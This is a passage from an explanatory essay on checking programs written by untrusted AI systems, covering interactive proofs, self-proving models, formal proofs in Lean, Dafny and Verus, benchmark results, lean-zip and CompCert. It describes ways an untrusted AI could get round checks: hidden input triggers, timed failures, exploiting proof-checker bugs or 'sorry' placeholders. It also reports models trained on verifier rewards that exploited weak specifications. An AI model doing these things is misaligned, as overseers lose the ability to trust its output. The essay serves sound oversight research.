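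AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, two AI systems from Google DeepMind, have found new methods of this kind for larger matrices. The expansion proves that a method works, so nobody has to trust the system or understand how it found the method. The checker has to use the right arithmetic, because some of AlphaTensor's methods are valid only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and would give wrong results for ordinary numbers.

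The expansion confirms that the method is correct, but not that a given program follows it. Finished code from an AI system could follow the method on most matrices and do something else on a few. As with sorting networks, the overseer can avoid this by accepting only the coefficients and running the method herself. Rounding is a separate problem, because the expansion assumes exact arithmetic and a computer may round each intermediate result.

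### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message from the program to the checker. In an interactive proof, the checker, called the verifier, can also send questions back. The other party is the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define the verifier's guarantees as follows:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that always convinces the verifier of a right answer.
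- Soundness: no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with probability greater than s, the soundness error.

Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier's full code and a record of the whole conversation. As in Freivalds' test, the prover must not see the verifier's random choices in advance.

Asking the prover questions makes it possible to check answers with no known short certificate. Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs differ by more than the labels on their points. If only the labels differed, the prover could certify it by listing which points correspond, but certifying that no such correspondence exists is much harder.

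The verifier can secretly pick one of the two graphs at random, relabel its points at random, and ask the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover is right only half the time. A prover who falsely claims the graphs are different therefore has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds.

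Amit and colleagues cite Adi Shamir's result that every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. This covers a wide range of problems, including which player can force a win in the game Hex on a board of any size. The verifier's work stays manageable, but the honest prover may need an impossible amount of time. Some narrower classes of problems, including those that split well into parallel steps, have proofs in which the prover's work is manageable too.

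Engineers are building interactive proofs into verification tools. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that uses one to certify its results. A model checker decides whether a system's design satisfies a formal specification.

A proof that a company ran a particular neural network on a particular input shows that the output came from that network, but the output may still be wrong. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that work on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved such computations, and it instead develops proofs of statistical claims about a model. An overseer could use these to check a developer's reported test scores without having to trust the developer, but a score is an average and does not show whether any single answer is correct.

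### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train a model to act as the prover for its own answers. They call the result a self-proving model and measure its verifiability, the probability that it convinces the verifier on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

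Verifiability is an average over inputs, so it can fall when people use different ones. Soundness holds for every input and every model. If the inputs change or somebody substitutes a malicious model, the verifier may reject more answers, but its chance of accepting a wrong one is still at most s.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using the certificate described above. A small model with 6.3 million parameters learned from pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, then had to return the divisor and its certificate for 1,000 new pairs. The verifier here sends no questions, and it never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

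| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model learned to give right answers much more easily than to prove them. After training on certificates alone, it failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, though about 97% of those answers were correct. Rewarding the model for accepted proofs helped but took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for each of the other methods. These rewards also work only if the model already produces some acceptable proofs, because it learns nothing from rejected ones.

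The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard procedure for finding the greatest common divisor. The model trained on them also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it was not just copying those examples.

The experiment shows that such training can work, but this task doesn't require a neural network, because a few lines of ordinary code find the divisor and its certificate every time. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for this one ability, and someone would have to write a verifier for every new task and prove it sound.

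Many developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a verifier supplies the rewards. Amit and colleagues regard this as an implementation of their method. However, a model trained this way comes with no guarantee for its next answer unless someone runs a sound verifier on that answer too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-proving models, whose answers a fixed verifier checks when the model is used, from prover–verifier games, which have mainly served as a training method.

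In a prover–verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that another can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines soundness for these games much as Amit and colleagues do, requiring the verifier to reject every wrong solution to every problem. But when the verifier is a trained model, developers can usually check this requirement only by testing, so they must again judge a program on inputs they have not tried.

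*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) lists self-proving models among the approaches that rely on hand-written verifiers, and studies learned verifiers instead. A learned verifier could check answers on tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer right. But it lacks the guarantee against every possible prover, which is the main reason to use an interactive proof with an untrusted AI system.

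### Tasks that lack this structure

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but most of their examples concern graphs, geometry and similar mathematical tasks. They also argue that many answers are hard to check without a certificate. If a program answers only "yes" or "no" and a fast checker could confirm its answers without a certificate, the checker could replace the program, because one could give it both answers and see which it accepted. So if computing the answer is slow, checking it without a certificate is slow too, unless the checker can query the program further.

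Some tasks have no formal specification, so nobody can prove that a verifier for them is sound. Barstad's human-answer predictor performs one such task. A useful check of its output would need a certificate showing that a person would really say "yes" to an argument, but nobody knows what such a certificate could contain. The same is true of long-range forecasts and judgements about whether an essay is persuasive.

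In principle, every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a certifying version. McConnell and colleagues construct one that returns its own code, the proof and a record of the run, which a checker can go through. They admit that the construction is impractical, and it can't be used when no one has a proof.

Self-correction requires a different kind of structure, a rule that connects the answer on one input to answers on random inputs. A leap-year function has a weak rule of this kind, because the calendar repeats every 400 years. The overseer can replace the year 48,731 with a random year that differs from it by a multiple of 400, to avoid a hidden trigger for that one year. But if the function is wrong about 1900 because its author forgot the rule about centuries, it will also be wrong about 2300, 2700 and every other substitute. The linear function avoids this problem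 because x + r can be any input, so errors cannot be concentrated among the substitutes for one x.

Questions in ordinary language rarely have even a weak rule. An overseer could reword a question at random before giving it to the human-answer predictor, but people sometimes answer differently when the wording changes. Comparing the predictions for different wordings would therefore neither prove an error nor rule one out.

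### When the checker rejects an answer

A rejected answer may still be right, as most of the unproved answers in Amit and colleagues' experiment were. But the overseer has to treat it as unusable and find another. Amit and colleagues suggest generating the answer again or finding a better model. Generating it again can work for a language model that varies its answers, but a deterministic program will return the same answer each time.

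Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer passes. If each check has soundness error s, the probability of accepting a wrong answer within k attempts can reach about ks. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' test and 1,000 attempts, this is about 0.1%. Using 40 rounds brings it below one in a billion and only doubles the computation for each check.

For matrix multiplication, self-correction offers a way to recover the answer, at least in arithmetic modulo a prime. The overseer splits A into a random matrix A₁ and the remainder A₂, and splits B in the same way. Then

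AB = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂.

The program receives a completely random pair of matrices for each of the four products, so a trigger for A and B has almost no effect. If the program is right on 99% of random pairs, all four products will be right at least 96% of the time. The overseer can also apply Freivalds' test to each product and split the matrices again if one fails. A program with memory could still work out A and B and stop returning correct products, but the overseer would be unlikely to accept a wrong one.

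Most tasks have no such method, so the overseer needs a fallback, such as a slower trusted program or a human expert. Even if she rarely uses it, the fallback can greatly increase the average time per answer. Suppose running the program and checking its answer takes 1.1 seconds, while the fallback takes 1,000 seconds. If the checker rejects 4% of answers, the average is about 41 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the fallback. If it rejects 0.1%, the average is about 2 seconds.

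The AI that wrote an untrusted program can also choose when the program fails. When each answer is checked, a hidden trigger that would have caused a wrong answer causes a rejection instead, perhaps when people most need an answer. A delivery company can wait for a slower program to find another route, but a flight-control system needs a safe fallback that can take over immediately.

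## Proving a program correct for every input

Checking each answer protects the overseer from wrong results, but she needs a fallback when the checker rejects one. A formal proof, written so that a machine can check it, can show in advance that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, including those no search would find.

A proof of this kind has four parts:

- The specification has preconditions, which say what inputs the program must handle, and postconditions, which say what must be true of its output.
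- The program can come from an AI system that nobody trusts.
- The proof can come from the same system.
- The proof checker, a small program from another source, confirms every step of the proof.

The overseer has to read the specification, because the proof establishes only that the program meets it, but she doesn't have to read the program or the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to check a proof that something else has found.

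Specifications can be long. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected about a thousand programs with proofs. The longest specification has 220 lines, compared with 334 for the longest program and 1,769 for the longest proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that its fast version always gives the same answers.

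### A proof that an adder works

Suppose a program adds x and y by counting:

1. Set total to x and left to y.
2. While left > 0, add 1 to total and subtract 1 from left.
3. Return total.

The precondition is that x and y are whole numbers and y ≥ 0. The postcondition is that the result equals x + y. The proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Here, the invariant is that what the program has counted so far and what it has left to count always make the right sum:

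total + left = x + y, and left ≥ 0.

The proof has four steps:

- At the start, total is x and left is y, so the invariant holds.
- Each round preserves it, because (total + 1) + (left − 1) = total + left, and left was at least 1 before the subtraction.
- The loop ends only when left is no longer above 0. Since left ≥ 0, it must be exactly 0, so total = x + y.
- The loop does end, because left falls by 1 each round and cannot go below 0.

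These steps cover infinitely many inputs. If the author added a hidden trigger that returned 5 for 68 and 57, the proof would have to show that 5 = 68 + 57, which is impossible. But the proof doesn't cover inputs that break the precondition. For example, if y is −1, the loop never runs and the program returns x.

The proof also assumes that numbers can grow without limit. On a computer that stores them in 64 bits, a total that passes 2^64 − 1 wraps around to 0, so the precondition must also require x + y < 2^64.

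*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes two kinds of tool for writing such proofs. In Dafny and in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, the proof writer supplies hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver fills in the routine steps. In Lean, the proof writer controls the whole proof, which takes longer but allows a wider range of mathematics.

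### How often AI systems produce proved programs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications for *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. "Vericoding" is their word for writing both a program and its proof from such a specification. They removed faulty tasks and gave most of the rest to nine models. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages from its earlier attempts.

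| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

An overseer can reach the higher figures by asking all nine models and keeping any program whose proof passes. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, whereas a wrong program can pass a set of tests by luck. The only danger in trying more candidates is that a wrong program may satisfy the specification because the specification has a gap.

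Much of the difference between languages remains when the problems are nearly the same. VERINA is a set of 189 Lean tasks, most of which Bursuc and colleagues translated into Dafny and Verus. At least one model solved 87.3% of the Dafny versions, 46.8% of the Verus versions and 25.4% of the Lean originals. Programs in Verus must deal with overflow, which Dafny's unlimited whole numbers avoid. Bursuc and colleagues think models do worse in Lean mainly because most of the Lean code they were trained on is mathematics. Tan later solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks with a system that breaks each proof into smaller goals.

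Models have improved quickly at adding proofs to existing Dafny programs. In June 2024, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68% of one set of 782 tasks. Just over a year later, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89%. Bursuc and colleagues report that 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the several models they counted.

On harder tasks, models write correct code far more often than they prove it correct. Xie and colleagues tested ten models on 1,006 programming contest problems, using Rust and Verus. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but produced a valid proof for only 13.82%. When it had to write the specification, the code and the proof from a description in words, it succeeded on 6.76%.

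In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 whole projects in Lean, with up to 90 minutes for each. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten left to prove, typically a group that depended on the same few invariants that the model had not found.

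Any one benchmark score may soon be out of date. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that models score close to the maximum on several established tests of formal reasoning, and that existing sets of verified-programming tasks are small.

A high "verified" rate may also be very weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval's Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program always stops, but not whether its answers were right.

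### lean-zip

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reports that Claude had minimal human guidance and no special training in proving theorems. The new library, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved several theorems about it, the main one being

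decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. The size limit came from the way Claude built the proof. In a later version, shown in a presentation on Lean's website, the user sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented the result in March 2026, and one of his slides reads "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input" (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). But the main theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, so it does not establish what happens when someone sends lean-zip a malformed file. Claude had also proved nothing about the part that reads ZIP archives.

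*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code had been proved correct and give up looking for bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but had found two other bugs.

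One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. The adder's extra precondition rules out this kind of overflow. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

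The other bug was in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip with no theorems. The parser uses the size recorded in a ZIP file for its contents without checking it. A 156-byte file can list a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip then crashes trying to allocate more memory than the computer has. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the actual file.

The absence of memory errors is good evidence about lean-zip but weaker evidence that its proofs helped, because Lean's design prevents most such errors in ordinary Lean code, with or without proofs. To see how much the proofs added, the tester would need to run the same fuzzers on a Lean library without proofs. The tester also used the fuzzers to look for crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back.

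### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved its optimisations correct. It allows a better comparison because other compilers do the same job without proofs. In a 2011 study, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith and found bugs in two places.

Six bugs that produced wrong code were in CompCert's front end, which had no proof. One of them made CompCert ignore the sign of −1 when compiling a comparison with a value that is always 0 or 1, so the compiled program treated −1 as the larger number.

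Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated instructions that put numbers such as −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit, so the proof was valid for the model but not for the real processor. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected them before they could run.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stages, where most optimisation happens, but they found none there in CompCert. This is strong evidence that the proofs helped, although CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC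 or LLVM and so has fewer places for bugs.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold when the program runs.

| Part | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | It omits a requirement or states the wrong one |
| Axioms | They contradict each other, so anything can be proved |
| Proof checker | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof |
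| Model of the machine | It omits a real limit, as CompCert's PowerPC model did |
| Compiler | It turns the proved code into machine code that does something else |
| Runtime and libraries | They corrupt memory, as Lean's runtime could |
| Unproved code around the program | It crashes or passes on bad data, as lean-zip's archive parser did |
| Hardware | A faulty chip changes the result |

Lean's proof checker has only a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit it. Several groups have written independent versions, and if one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. The presentation on Lean's website describes Dafny's trusted base as "vast". That description comes from the developers of a competing tool, but Dafny users do have to trust a much larger automatic system.

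Developers can sometimes replace one part of the trusted base with another. SampCert, a proved library that Amazon uses to add random noise to private data, converts Lean code into a program with its own tool instead of the Lean compiler, so its users have to trust that tool.

An honest author is unlikely to exploit a bug in the proof checker by accident, but an untrusted AI system could search for one. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* describes attempts to find such bugs first by fuzzing the proof checker Lean for a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Anyone with such a proof could use it to prove any other statement, including that an incorrect program is correct.

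There are also easier ways to cheat. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Verus has similar commands for assuming a fact without proving it. These are useful for unfinished work, but a careless overseer could mistake the result for a complete proof. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with a setting that forbids these commands. Ye and colleagues copied only the permitted parts of each agent's work into a clean project and rejected any new axioms. They also screened for a Lean feature that makes the computer run code other than what the theorem covers. An overseer needs similar precautions and should compile the proved source code herself instead of accepting an already compiled program.

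### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers running time only if the specification does. The counting adder is correct, and the proof shows that its loop ends, but if y is close to 2^64, a computer doing a billion rounds of the loop a second takes about 585 years to answer.

AI agents sometimes give up speed to make a proof easier. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined by hand, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved that their own versions met all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. An overseer can measure speed without an oracle and set a time limit, but she then needs a fallback for inputs on which the program exceeds the limit.

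Most proofs assume that the computer always has enough memory, so a program proved to meet its postcondition can still crash if memory runs out.

A program can also reveal secrets through its running time. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the example of an encryption library whose steps depend on the secret key. All its outputs are right, but an attacker who times the library can learn something about the key. To rule this out, the specification must forbid the key from affecting which steps the program takes or which memory it uses. The proof must then describe the program in enough detail to include those steps.

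Some useful guarantees don't need a full specification. An ordinary Lean function that avoids the language's unsafe features can't read the clock, use the network or remember earlier runs. Self-correction requires a program that doesn't remember earlier runs, so an overseer could rely on Lean for that guarantee even if nobody had proved the program's answers correct.

### Research programmes built on proof

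Some researchers want to use formal proof to make advanced AI systems safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed one such approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, in a 2024 white paper. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

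The model is the hardest part to get right. CompCert's model left out a limit of a processor, even though the manufacturer had documented that processor in detail. There is no comparable documentation for an economy or a human mind, and a proof based on a wrong model could give false confidence about the real world.

Scalable formal oversight is Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono's term for the broader use of formal methods to control and audit the work of untrusted AI systems. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues that such audits have two advantages: they work the same way whatever model wrote the code, and their reliability depends on the formal method instead of statistics. The post also calls for verifiers and sandboxes that can withstand attack, and for better tools for writing specifications. It predicts that the other problems can't be solved in practice without better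 specification tools.

### Objections about cost

Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. Tan reports that published projects often have 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code, and that large projects can take experts years. Even stating what to prove can take a long time. In one pure mathematics project, a team of experts needed a month to translate the key theorem's statement into Lean.

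Supporters reply that AI is making proofs much cheaper, and lean-zip is not their only example:

- Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for smart contracts. The presentation on Lean's website reports that the 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine parts, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.
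- De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems about it. He wrote none of the code.
- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes an automated system that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work. It also found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

These are successes that their developers chose to report, so they show what is possible but not how often an attempt works. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* claims that the barrier is now the quality of the proof tools, not the ability of AI systems. The results from Vero count against this, because the best agent there failed to finish 16 of 43 projects even with full use of Lean. The essay also concedes that AI can't yet prove a program like Claude's 100,000-line C compiler correct.

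For such a program, random testing of the kind Regehr did still takes far less work than a proof. A proof would be much more useful to someone who expects an attacker to choose the inputs, because it would cover those inputs too. When a full proof would take too much work, developers can prove only the most critical parts correct and test the others, as long as they remember which parts they proved.

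### Objections about scope

A formal proof can establish that an answer is right only if someone can formally define "right". *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* acknowledges that code could meet every stated safety condition and still be dangerous in a way nobody specified, for instance by containing text that harms the people who read it. The post also says that formal methods may be of little use for tasks other than writing code.

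The post's author argued that even a method limited to code would be valuable, because code is one of the most powerful and dangerous things AI systems produce. A commenter objected that the research could also make misaligned systems better at programming. The author shared the concern but expected AI to surpass people at programming soon anyway, and wanted formal methods to be ready by then.

Barstad's human-answer predictor has no formal specification, but an overseer could still demand a proof that the program around it never uses the network and can output only "yes" or "no". These restrictions would limit the harm a bad predictor could do directly, but the overseer would not know whether a particular "yes" was right.

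## Whether the specification says what was meant

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still do the wrong thing, because the specification may not describe what people wanted. Suppose the only postcondition for a sorting program is that no element of the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rules out that program and leaves exactly one possible output for any list of integers. A list of people sorted by age may still have several possible outputs, because two people of the same age could appear in either order.

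The main theorem about lean-zip has a similar gap, because a compressor and decompressor that change nothing would also return the original data. But *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that lean-zip's proofs also cover DEFLATE, the format zlib uses for compressed data. Some of these theorems describe the compressed bits. At one compression level, for example, the output must be the data written in a fixed code, followed by enough zeros to fill the last byte. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would not meet this requirement.

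These theorems are only useful if the Lean description of DEFLATE matches the published standard, which is written in English. Senjak (2018) faced the same problem when formalising DEFLATE in Coq, a similar proof assistant. Besides proving that decompression reverses compression, Senjak tested the formal description of the standard.

A correct description of the format doesn't require files to become smaller. DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data, so a program that wrote only such blocks would produce valid files that decompress correctly. Anyone who wants small files also has to measure the size of the program's output.

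### Weak, over-strict and mistaken specifications

A weak specification permits wrong outputs, so a wrong program can have a valid proof. If the specification is too strict, it forbids right outputs, and a correct program may have no proof. A specification can also state the wrong aim. For example, someone who has forgotten the rule about centuries might require a leap-year function to return "true" for exactly the years divisible by 4. The faulty function from earlier would then have a valid proof.

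This specification is both weak and over-strict, because for 1900 it permits the wrong answer, "true", and forbids the right one, "false". But its author would find nothing wrong however carefully they read it, because it states exactly what they believe.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the other faults with a program that searches an ordered list. The program must return the first position of a given number, or −1 if the number is missing. Positions are counted from 0, so in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1.

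| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers | A proved program may be wrong on those lists |
| The precondition allows lists that are out of order | A fast search that relies on the order has no proof |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | A proved program may return 3 instead of 1 |
| The postcondition forbids −1 | No program can meet it when the number is missing |

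A stricter precondition therefore makes the whole specification weaker, because the program has to handle fewer inputs.

Researchers usually describe these faults as failures of "soundness" or "completeness", but they disagree about which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a postcondition sound if it rejects every wrong output. Xie and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts every correct program, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. A reader has to check the definitions before comparing the papers' scores.

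### Testing a specification on right and wrong outputs

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that most existing work judges a specification by whether a given program satisfies it. If the program is correct, this can expose a specification that is too strict, but a specification that required nothing would pass.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a test that can also expose weak specifications. The tester takes an input whose right output she knows and checks that the specification accepts that output. She then changes the output and checks that the specification rejects the changed version. She can do this before anyone writes the program.

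One specification tested this way was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to be in the result. The same evaluation found inconsistencies in two other specifications, caused by copying and pasting. The reviewers had missed these too.

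The altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people or AI systems would make. Xie and colleagues obtained many of theirs by altering correct programs and running them. For each task, a model wrote five plausible but flawed versions of the program, and the researchers kept those that passed some but not all tests. A separate tool made small changes to the code. If these methods did not produce enough wrong outputs, they altered correct outputs directly.

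The method exposed 60 weak postconditions in a benchmark of 1,006 tasks that human experts had already reviewed. One task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions. The method requires specifications that a computer can run, and 85% of the postconditions could be put in that form. People had to review the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website where contestants try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs. They tested the specifications using wrong outputs taken from the site. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid input and right output for 76.6% of the problems. When the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, its score fell to 57.8%, so about a quarter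 of the specifications that passed the first test were too weak.

These tests can still miss a hidden exception in the specification. For example, a leap-year specification might permit either answer for the year 48,731. A tester is more likely to notice the exception by reading the specification, if it is short, and she can also demand a proof that it permits only one answer for each year.

### Proving that only one output is allowed

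Write S(x, y) for "the specification accepts output y on input x". The specification determines a unique output if, for every permitted input x and all outputs y and z,

if S(x, y) and S(x, z), then y = z.

For sorting integers, the proof is short. The first element of the output must be the smallest number in the input, the next must be the smallest of those that remain, and so on. An AI system can write the proof and a machine can check it. The overseer can rely on the proved program to confirm that an acceptable output exists, since the program returns one for every permitted input.

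A proof that the specification accepts at most one answer per input rules out an exception that permits either answer for 48,731. It also makes tests of the specification more informative. If the specification accepts the known right answer for 1900, it must reject every other answer for 1900, so the tester doesn't need to make up wrong answers to check.

But a specification that permits only one output for each input can still require the wrong one. The mistaken leap-year specification determines a unique answer for every year, and so would a specification that was wrong only for the year 48,731. Only testing that year or reading the specification carefully would expose the error.

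Many tasks have more than one right output. A route planner may find two shortest routes, and a user may not care which one it returns. A specification that accepted only one of them would be too strict.

### Asking for two programs that disagree

If an overseer can't get a proof of uniqueness, she can ask for two programs that both meet the specification but give different outputs on some input. With the weak specification for shared elements, one program could return [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], while the other returns an empty list. She can see from this example that the specification is too weak, even if she can't read formal logic. If the programs differ only in the order of the elements, she can decide whether the order matters.

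Barstad calls this freedom to disagree "wiggle room". If nobody produces such a pair of programs, that is as hard to interpret as a challenger offering no counterexample in a contest to find one.

Lahiri and colleagues use disagreement between programs before there is a specification. Their system, TiCoder, writes several candidate programs from a description in words, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user what the output should be. For the shared-elements task, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. An answer of "no" shows that the result shouldn't contain repeats.

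In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the difference is large. Like differential testing, TiCoder misses any mistake that all the candidate programs share.

### Translating it back into plain language

An overseer can also give the formal specification to a model that has not seen the original request, ask it for a plain-language description, and compare that description with the request. If the description of a sorting specification mentions only that the output is in order, she may notice that a requirement is missing. She should first remove descriptive names from the specification, because a model that sees a function called "sort" might describe what sorting programs normally do instead of what this specification requires.

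Clover, a method that Chuyue Sun and colleagues published in 2024, looks for inconsistencies between a program, its formal specification and its description in words. One check rebuilds the program from the specification and compares it with the original. A specification that requires only ordered output does not contain enough information to rebuild a sorting program, so a mismatch between the two programs can reveal that the specification is too weak.

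Clover relies partly on language models to make these comparisons, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that such judges can miss subtle errors. When they had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones, or about 26%. This figure doesn't measure Clover's error rate, because Clover makes several different checks. Any consistency check, however, can miss an accidental or deliberate error shared by the program, the specification and the description.

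### How well AI systems write specifications

The VERINA tasks mentioned earlier test specifications as well as proofs. In the original *VERINA* experiments, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave each model one attempt at each part of a task. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72.6% of its programs, 52.3% of its specifications and 4.9% of its proofs correct. To score a specification, the researchers first tried to prove it equivalent to one checked by people. If they found no proof, they tested the specification on right and wrong outputs.

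The table compares this result with the best scores from two benchmarks published in 2026.

| Benchmark | Best model | Correct specifications | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | o3 | 52.3% | 72.6% |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% |
| Verus-SpecBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | – |

The tasks, languages and rules differ, so the table doesn't show how fast models are improving. Verus-SpecBench, the set of 581 Codeforces problems, let models run tools and revise their work for up to 75 minutes. The true rates may also be somewhat lower, since the tests can miss faults.

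Proofs have the lowest success rates, but a failed proof is much less dangerous than a faulty specification, because the proof checker catches it.

Models can often solve a problem that they can't specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where each input has one correct output and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

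Showing a model the program can make its specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a task description and a program that was sometimes wrong. When the program was wrong, the models could write a weak specification or one that copied the program's mistake, and better prompts did not fully solve this. Ye and colleagues found that even a correct program helped little and sometimes made the specification worse. An overseer can therefore have the specification written first, from the description alone, with little loss of quality.

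Developers who train models to produce proved programs need especially good specifications. Tan rewarded models whenever Dafny accepted their programs, and the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained models to revise their work using Dafny's feedback, which raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two experiments used different tasks and training methods, comparing them does not show how much of the first improvement came from exploiting weak specifications.

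### Tasks with no known formal specification

Most of these experiments used small, self-contained problems with clear answers. Lahiri notes that even for some ordinary software, such as a machine-learning pipeline, it is unclear what a postcondition would be. For other tasks, people can state the aim in a sentence, but nobody knows how to turn it into a condition a machine can check.

A formal specification for Barstad's human-answer predictor would have to define what a particular person would say. The definition could be a record of the person's past answers, but that would cover only the questions they have already answered. A trained model of the person would cover every question, but a proof would then show only that the predictor agrees with the model. The overseer would still have to find out whether the model agrees with the person.

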